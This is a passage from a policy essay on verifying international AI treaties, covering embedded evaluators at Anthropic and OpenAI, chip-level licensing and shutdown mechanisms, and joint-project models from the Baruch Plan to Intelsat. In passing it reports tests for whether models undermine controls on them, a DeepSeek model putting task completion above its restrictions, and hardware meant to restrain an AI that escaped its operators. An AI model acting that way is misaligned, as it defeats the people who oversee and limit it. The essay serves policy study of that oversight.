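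Anthropic has given the wider access. In October it admitted six people from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain material, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

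METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The consultancy Accenture also works inside Anthropic, but the company pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

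The most detailed findings so far come from an assessment that METR began in August, before the pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the new programme in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

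Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern, and treaty inspectors would meet it at every American laboratory, where some of them would be working for the rival government. METR could at least publish its conclusions, including one the company may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

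OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people have four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

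Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce staff were to start a six-week visit in early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

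Altman had used that phrase in his September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

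OpenAI's pilot resembles a voluntary offer to the IAEA, because in both the host decides what the visitors may see. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to real inspection, but Anthropic chose METR and can end the access without breaching a treaty. Both programmes show that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer, but not yet that a developer would tolerate an inspector it had not chosen, especially one from a rival power.

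### What Chinese developers allow

No Chinese developer appears to have announced an equivalent. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had published results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested more in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. It also found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers to assess a model simply for being highly capable.

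Staff at Chinese laboratories also have fewer ways to report concerns. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many of these laboratories withhold details of their internal tests and have no whistleblower policy. Rules from 2025 require companies to tell the authorities about serious cybersecurity incidents, but not to tell the public. The Chinese government could therefore know a good deal about its own developers without other governments learning any of it. A treaty would need to require much larger changes from Chinese companies than from Anthropic, which already has outsiders on site.

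Outsiders can still examine some Chinese models without an invitation. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1 by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company. Fangcun found large improvements, but also cases where the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive noted that outside researchers can examine more of a model when its weights are published than when it is closed.

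Other states would still have the same opening if China refused to join a treaty. They could test its published models and use their own intelligence services, the one layer in Baker and colleagues' scheme that a state may be able to operate alone. If the United States refused, they would have less information, since its leading developers do not publish the weights of their best models. Foreign regulators could demand information as a condition of doing business in their markets, as the European Union does, but they could not send inspectors into American data centres without US consent.

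## Controls built into AI chips

Controls built into AI chips would stay in place even after a government expelled inspectors. The strictest version would disable the chips unless other states kept approving their use, which could make it hard for a leading power to break the treaty even after deciding to. Engineers have built some of the parts, but the complete system is still a proposal. The states it would have to restrain are also the best equipped to design, make and take apart AI chips.

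### How a chip could apply a treaty rule

The fullest proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set out for ARIA, a British government research agency. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure together with a smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could apply a rule in four steps:

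1. It counts the operations the AI chip performs on a model and puts the number in a digitally signed record.
2. It sends the record along with the chip's results, so that the processors on other chips can add their own counts.
3. It compares the running total with the agreed limit and blocks any work that would exceed it.
4. It checks that the chip has a current licence and stops the chip if the licence has expired.

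Suppose the treaty allows 10^24 FLOP per model, and three groups of chips have contributed 4 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model. The total is 9 × 10^23, so the developer can prove that the model is under the limit without revealing the exact figure or the code. If the developer tries to add another 2 × 10^23, the processors block it because the total would reach 1.1 × 10^24.

Petrie and colleagues prefer a licence that expires to a stop command, because the chip's owner decides which messages reach it and could block the command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ramiah and colleagues, proposes licences that run out after a fixed amount of computation. A time limit alone could not enforce a low ceiling on computation. On the assumptions behind MIRI's November draft, 130 H100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP within a single 90-day licence, so the processors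 would also have to track the total computation across chips.

### From reporting to shutdown

States could adopt some of these functions without the others. If they chose only reporting, the chips would produce signed records and the owner would decide whether to share them. A government could stop sharing at any time, but the other parties would notice and would have to impose any penalty themselves.

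Location checks would help the parties find chips that someone had moved or sold on. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This usually identifies the country but not the building. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as an advantage, because a government can show roughly where its chips are without letting anyone into the building.

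Built-in limits go further, because the chip itself blocks forbidden work. Every chip applies the same rule, so an official cannot quietly exempt a favoured company. But the rule must be based on something the processor can measure. Petrie and colleagues point out that if someone uses a model to search a computer system for flaws, the chip cannot detect whether that person wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

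Shutting down an offender's chips lets other states single it out. A chip with an expired licence could fall back to a basic mode that still ran small jobs and previously approved work, so a penalty for illegal training would not also shut down a hospital's software. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that this mode would be very hard to build into early versions of the controls.

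### Five keys and a 90-day licence

If one government issued all the licences, it could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. The treaty could prevent this by giving several states each a secret cryptographic key for signing licences and new rules. The chips would accept a licence or rule only if it carried enough valid signatures.

Suppose the United States, China, India, France and Brazil each hold one signing key. Each country's chips run on a separate 90-day licence, which needs three signatures to be valid. On day 20, China refuses an inspection, and the United States, India and France decide not to sign the next licence for chips in China. Only China and Brazil sign it, so the chips stop on day 90. No one has to force their way into a Chinese data centre to stop them, and China cannot veto the shutdown.

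In this example the penalty takes effect 70 days after the refusal. That is soon enough to interrupt a four-month training run like the one in the Nevada example, if its chips carry the mechanism, but a run of a few days could finish within one licence period. Shorter licences would bring the penalty sooner but leave less time to settle a dispute or correct an error before the chips stopped.

If one state withholds its key, the chips keep running, because the other four can still supply the three signatures needed. This prevents the United States and China from shutting down each other's chips alone. But India, France and Brazil could together stop the chips of both leading powers, which hold only two keys between them.

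If there are *n* keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 states must refuse to stop a chip, so *k* determines what a leading power can do alone.

| Signatures needed, out of five | States that must refuse to stop a chip | What the United States can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Keep its own chips running, whatever the others decide |
| 3 | 3 | Neither keep its chips running nor stop anyone else's |
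| 4 | 2 | The same, but it needs only one partner to stop another state's chips |
| 5 | 1 | Stop any other state's chips, but not keep its own running |

Requiring all five signatures restores each state's veto, but the effect of a veto depends on the decision. If the states are voting on a stricter training limit, one refusal leaves the old limit in force, as a veto usually does. If they are renewing licences, one refusal stops the chips from working. The United States and China could therefore each shut down all of the other's data centres within 90 days, and neither could prevent it.

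Under this last arrangement, any signatory can halt AI development by withholding its key. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats it as the favourable case for a treaty, and expects that without it the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But the arrangement would also let any one of the five threaten to stop the whole industry over an unrelated quarrel. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism would gain even more from such a threat.

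Aarne and Petrie would therefore use two thresholds. Every key holder would have to sign a new rule, but a majority could extend the current one. In the five-state example, any three could keep the chips running under the present training limit, while lowering it would take all five. They chose this partly because they expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules. Without a veto, the others could agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one country.

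This compromise would hold a leading power to the rules it accepted when it joined, which MIRI's council of two cannot do. But a state that wanted to escape the treaty's purpose could refuse to lower the ceiling and wait for training methods to improve.

### What engineers have built

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts that built-in controls need. It counts its own operations, measures its power use and holds secret keys fixed at the factory. It also checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and can prove to an outsider how it has been set up. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined these features in a 2024 study, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises.

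The RAND study also described "offline licensing", in which a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sold processor features under a similar system. But Nvidia had designed the H100's protections to keep cloud customers' data private from one another, and they did not protect the chip from an attacker who physically possessed it, as a government would.

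Ansari reviewed published work to rate 20 hardware and administrative mechanisms, but ran no new tests. The mechanisms a treaty would need most were among the least developed.

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Operation counters and signed reports on the H100 | Records of a whole training run that a hostile government could not falsify |
| Location checks | Software methods that could work on existing chips | Versions with strong protection against tampering |
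| Limits on use | Simulated controls that slow a chip down | A secure AI chip that enforces a training limit |
| Shutdown by licence | Circuit designs, and licences for features of ordinary processors | A working prototype secure enough for a treaty |
| Shared keys | Written proposals | Any prototype |

Of these controls, location checks are the closest to being used. By late 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to respond. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers for such checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

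James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a shutdown mechanism made of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which would disable part of it when the licence ran out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of those on an H100. Ansari thinks this is too little room once the blocks include protection against attack. Petrie acknowledges other problems, including the risk that a faulty block could stop lawful work. Each authorisation would also require the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which the operators of a data centre cut off from the internet might refuse.

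*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, 2026) reports the most concrete recent test, a simulation of an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, running calculations typical of trained language models. The researchers reduced the chip's memory resources, such as the size and speed of a store shared by its processing units. Cutting one of these to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second. The controls would need fewer than about 10,000 small storage circuits, a negligible addition to a chip of that size.

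These results suggest that a treaty could slow an offender's chips in stages instead of shutting them off. But Ma and Forzani designed the controls mainly to restrain an AI system that had escaped its operators, and they assumed that no attacker could alter the chip itself. Treaty negotiators could not assume that about the United States or China.

The cost of a full mechanism is also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that developers would accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in the cost of a data centre, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be $100–200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. These are guesses about what developers would accept, and a secure enclosure could cost more.

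### A leading power with the chips in its hands

A government restrained by a treaty would control the buildings that housed the treaty's mechanism, and it could assign its best laboratories to defeating it. Ansari concludes that protection against such an opponent does not need to be perfect. Altering chips one at a time is slow, and a large training run needs thousands of them. The mechanism would work if large-scale tampering were expensive and left traces that someone could find later.

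Someone would then have to look for those traces. Aarne and Petrie would register every chip, inspect random samples, install cameras and require explanations for periods when a chip was switched off. Hardware could therefore reduce how much inspectors needed to see, but they would still have to enter the buildings where the chips are kept. If a government expelled the inspectors, the licences could run out, which is a stronger response than the IAEA has when a state stops cooperating.

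A government could also influence the mechanism before the chips left the factory. China would suspect that American chips hid a control only Washington could use, or a way for Americans to escape the rules, and Washington would suspect the same of Chinese chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design for both sides to examine, or having experts from both sides design it together, justifying each choice to one another. If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only while both processors agreed. Duplication might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

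Testing could catch large-scale cheating in the factories. If international testers took apart one in every thousand finished devices and could recognise an altered one, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices and a chance above 99.9 per cent of catching a batch of 10,000. A state could still get a few altered devices past the testers, enough to steal or modify a finished model but not to train a very large one.

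Chips that states already own are harder to deal with. Petrie and Aarne estimate that companies would need one to four years to add the mechanism to all leading designs. Newer chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the older ones useless for frontier training. If chip companies had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. This estimate holds only if the number of chips keeps growing at its recent pace.

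Even that estimate is optimistic for a treaty with a low limit, because it covers only training at the frontier. Old chips could still be used to exceed a ceiling like MIRI's for as long as they worked. The parties would need to count the old chips and either destroy them or fit them with external devices. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most of them because a few companies own the great majority, but they concede that it could not prove that a government had no secret data centre.

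Finally, a state that can manufacture AI chips can leave by making new ones without the mechanism. The time this would take is one of the design's main attractions. A state can end its legal duties under the NPT in three months, but a state leaving a chip treaty might still have to wait years for a large new stock of unrestricted chips, and the others could see the factories at work and respond.

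The delay becomes dangerous if a state has secretly found a way around the mechanism. The honest states' chips would still obey the old limit while the cheating state trained whatever it liked. If changing the rules required every key, the cheating state could also stop the others from lifting their limit. Under a treaty that relied only on reporting, the others could resume training as soon as they discovered the breach. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one with built-in limits, as long as the reporting could be trusted.

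This argument weakens the case for the strictest version of this design, because the chips that are hardest for an honest state to release from the limit also leave it most exposed if another state cheats successfully. A treaty could reduce the danger by letting a majority suspend the limit after finding a serious breach, but a false accusation could then lift the limit for everyone.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

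Chinese officials have already objected to the idea of foreign control over chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a hidden control.

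Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. Its chief security officer added that building one in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. The original text also required exporters to report chips that reached unauthorized users, and called for the government to study further security features. The bill did not require a remote off-switch, and it had not become law when China summoned Nvidia.

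The bill's location checks were a one-sided control. The American government would learn where Chinese customers kept their chips without revealing anything about chips in the United States. If it could also withhold licences, it could stop China's data centres while American developers continued. China would see this as a new form of self-exemption, even if the United States used the power only to enforce a reasonable safety rule.

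For control to be mutual, the chips in American data centres would have to carry the same mechanism, be subject to the same rules and stop under the same conditions. Both countries would also have to be able to examine the design and the factories. Giving China a key would not be enough. Even so, Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative, because many states would refuse to let foreigners control important infrastructure in this way.

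Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls and companies' own security needs to attract funding for much of the early engineering. Governments could then adapt the technology for a treaty. This may be the fastest route, since no treaty yet exists to fund the work. Ordinary use would also expose faults before anyone relied on the mechanism to restrain a rival. But the H20 dispute suggests that China would distrust a design that began as an American export control, which could prolong negotiations enough to cancel out the time saved in engineering.

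If China stayed out of the treaty, the parties could agree to sell it only chips that carried the mechanism. That would again be one-sided control, and it would give China another reason to rely on chips it makes itself. Ansari cites a game-theory study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation.

The design would work even less well if the United States refused to join. Its chip companies could leave the mechanism out of the chips they supplied to American data centres. Other states could insist on it only by threatening to cut off access to the factories and machines that American chip designers depend on.

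## Joint international projects to build advanced AI

Controls built into chips can limit a national AI project, but the project still belongs to one government or its companies. If a joint project owned by several states were the only organisation allowed to do dangerous AI work, no member would have its own programme to exempt from the rules. The United States made the first proposal of this kind in 1946, for atomic energy.

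### Taking the dangerous work away from states

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, wrote most of the report. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member of the board. The State Department published the report that March as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

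Most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its government intended. AI inspectors face a similar problem. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the consultants thought that judging governments' intentions at nuclear plants would take a great many highly trained inspectors, and that good scientists would not want to do police work. They also expected rivalry between national programmes to push governments into cheating.

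The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. States could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make cheating easy to recognise. Only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so a state that mined its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it planned to do with the ore. The Authority's scientists would also know the technology well enough to spot new ways of misusing it.

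The plan relied on the consultants' belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power, so that states could safely keep ordinary reactors. The congressional study noted that by 1972 no one had shown that this worked in practice. AI proposals make a similar assumption when they treat models trained below some amount of computation as safe to leave outside the project.

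### The Baruch Plan and the order of disarmament

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to take an American plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept international control of the dangerous plants but weakened the Authority's claim to the mines. His main addition was that the treaty would list violations, such as seizing an Authority plant, and set the penalties in advance. He told the delegates that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," so no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape a penalty.

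Some of those delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson thought the clause would achieve little, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule.

The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after a system of control was working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to uranium surveys and give up trying to build its own bomb. If the process broke down halfway, the United States would have atomic weapons and the Soviet Union would not.

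Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. The United States would have lost its arsenal before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building one. Truman refused any such agreement without guarantees about Soviet weapons, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

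The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto and to international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let outsiders interfere in a state's internal affairs. Better timing might not have been enough. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

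On 20 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in principle by ten votes to none. Poland abstained and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion, as The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported. Ten days later the commission adopted its full report, again by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report included the ban on vetoes over punishment, according to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946).

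The commission could only make recommendations, however. Its report went to the Security Council, where the plan to remove the veto was still subject to the existing veto. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's work. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

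In 1964 the United States shared a strategic technology by founding Intelsat with its allies. The organisation built and owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but wanted partners partly because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

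Members invested in the system, paid to use it and shared the returns. Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with just over 60 per cent of the votes, and a cap on the votes of later members guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which gave the allies some protection. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

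The 1964 agreement was temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one in return for early control, and it expected its technical lead to shrink. Members agreed on the new text in 1971, and it took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up regional systems. By then the United States had won the dispute it cared about most, which was over what kind of satellite to use.

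Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power can accept a smaller share of control and remain a member. But the United States kept more power than its share of the votes reflected. Its armed forces kept their own satellites, and Western European countries still depended on American rockets. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only for experimental use, so that it would not compete with Intelsat. This restriction helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

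Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade. Regional satellite systems began competing with it in the 1980s, followed by fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's political reason for supporting Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### CERN and the proposals named after it

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more familiar model, but it never had a monopoly on a strategic technology. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote in its council, and its scientists publish their results. Members kept their national laboratories, and the United States built its own accelerators without joining. A state that left CERN would lose access to its accelerators but would not fall behind in weapons or industry.

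Many proposals for a "CERN for AI" would add another AI developer without stopping the existing ones, so a leading power could help pay for one and keep developing AI at home as before. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, called in 2017 for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN because he thought universities and companies were each doing too narrow a kind of research. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its planned €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres to a CERN for AI. The fund was meant to give European researchers and companies more computing power.

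### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a stricter design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs, and would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or disobeyed.

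MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as the best existing ones, but provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they could not prove a model was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work at a heavily guarded site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Their contracts would bar them from doing similar work after they left. The first products would be tools for particular scientific problems, such as finding new medicines, and all members would share the results.

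Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to this. In *Taking control* (2023), a later version of the plan, world leaders and AI experts decide when new development is safe. The plan has no voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the American and Chinese leaders disagreed.

MAGIC would also find cheating harder to recognise than Lilienthal's Authority would have. A state with its own uranium mine would have been breaking the Authority's rules, but a company could lawfully own AI chips under MAGIC, so inspectors would have to judge how the company used them. The 1946 consultants wanted to avoid that kind of judgement. MAGIC could avoid it only by owning every large data centre as well, and most of the AI industry would then have to rent its computers from an international organisation.

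### Forethought's charter

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed proposal on who decides. It includes a draft treaty, though it is a rough note and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The author calls the project "Intelsat for AGI".

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, would not be a founder, because the author hopes that leaving it out would make China more willing to join. China could join later as an ordinary member, since the author assumes that the United States would reject it as a founder.

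| | Terms of the charter |
|---|---|
| Shares | United States 52%; the other eight founders 15% together; 23% for sale to other states and companies; 10% for states that obey the training limit |
| Votes | In proportion to shares, but only states vote |
| Ordinary decisions | More than half of the votes |
| Major decisions | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Monopoly | Members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP |
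| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding states; leaders of every founding state have access to kill switches |
| Benefits for members | Profits in proportion to investment; the right to buy the best chips |
| Benefits for non-members that obey | A share of the profits; limited access to the models; a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty |
| Penalty for states that do not | No AI-related trade |

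Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract. Compliant states would split half of the shares set aside for them equally and the other half in proportion to population. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent of the project.

The project would encrypt its model weights and require at least six of the nine founders to agree to unlock them. Shamir's secret sharing is one suitable method. The decryption key is one point on a mathematical curve, and each founder holds a different point. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five cannot learn anything about the key.

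The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. It does not mention the approval of two-thirds of the founders, which is one of the charter's main protections. If only the founders had bought shares, and the shares set aside for non-members carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could make every decision alone. Other states would have to buy more than 11 per cent of the project to bring the US share of the votes below two-thirds.

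### Could the host seize the project?

Baruch worried about the same danger. He estimated that a state which seized an Authority plant could make a bomb within a year, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so he wanted to spread the plants around the world. Seizing an AI data centre would give other states much less warning. Dividing the key to a model's weights protects them in storage, but they have to be unlocked while the model is running, so the host could start using it the same day.

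The kill switches address this risk, but the host could cut communications before anyone used them. Chip licences that expired unless the other founders renewed them would avoid this weakness. *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the charter, expresses doubt in a footnote that the United States would accept kill switches at all. A milder alternative would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the United States would keep more than half of the chips after a seizure.

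A host can also deny its partners what they paid for. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion to help build Eurodif, a jointly owned uranium enrichment plant in France, and expected a share of the output. After its 1979 revolution Iran cancelled the arrangement, then changed its mind. France eventually repaid the loan, but Iran never received any enriched uranium.

A neutral host would be less able to exploit the project's data centre if it seized it, but it might not be able to stop a stronger state from seizing it. Singapore would be a difficult place to put the world's largest data centre, since it stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much electricity and land. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing plans for military threats and for attempts to take power from inside the project. Such plans could speed up the response,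 but the members would still need a physical way to stop the machines.

### Would the largest shareholder be in control?

Forethought's charter would deliberately give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone and block all others. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the other members could not penalise the United States without its consent. The author thinks the United States would not accept less than a majority, and that the likely alternative is American control without any foreign votes.

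The draft treaty also gives the United States a simple way to exempt itself. Approving a member's own training run above 10^27 FLOP is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could use its majority to approve an American run outside the project, provided it accepted oversight to keep the model from automating much of AI research. The parties could prevent this by making such approvals major decisions and barring a state from voting on its own request.

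The charter is meant to be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But the United States accepted a smaller role in Intelsat while its technical lead was shrinking, and the first state to control AGI might be further ahead than ever when negotiations began. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. The other members would be safer if the charter automatically reduced the American share on fixed dates.

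### Would the leading powers give up their advantage?

Forethought lists several reasons for the United States to join. It could share the cost, recruit talented foreigners and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, its allies could threaten to withhold equipment, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The author thinks these threats would not need to be very credible, because the charter asks so little of the United States. Asking so little is also the charter's main weakness as a way to bind a leading power.

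China would have more reason to refuse. It would have to stop training its largest models while an American-led project pulled ahead, and trust the others' promises about how they used AGI. In return, it could buy at most 23 per cent of the shares. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. China could make the same charge with better evidence, because the author presents the charter as a way for the United States to entrench its dominance. If China refused, the members would cut off AI-related trade with it, but they could not send inspectors to its data centres. The author accepts that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict.

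A project that the United States and China owned equally would be fairer, but they would again face the 1946 problem of who goes first. If American companies handed over their models first, China could study them and leave, and if China stopped training first, the United States could delay and keep its lead. The two countries might transfer their chips to the project in matched stages, say a tenth of each country's declared stock every three months. The United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China until the last stage, so continuing would not weaken either country relative to the other.

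Models are harder to transfer fully than weapons, because a government can hand over a model and still keep a copy. The project would therefore need to control any chips on which the government could run its copy, including undeclared ones.

The project would be much smaller if both leading powers stayed out, since the rest of the world has less than a fifth of all AI computing power.

### Concentrated power and faster development

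The strongest objection to a successful joint project is that it would put the most capable AI in one place. Whoever took control of it, whether a member government or the project's own managers, would have no rival of similar strength. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks an American government project would be worse. It expects a coalition of democracies to insist on checks because each member would fear losing power to the others. The draft would also let members prohibit an AI that was loyal to one country or person.

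This is a good answer to someone who expects a single American project anyway. It is a less convincing reason to replace several competing companies, since none of them has a monopoly to abuse.

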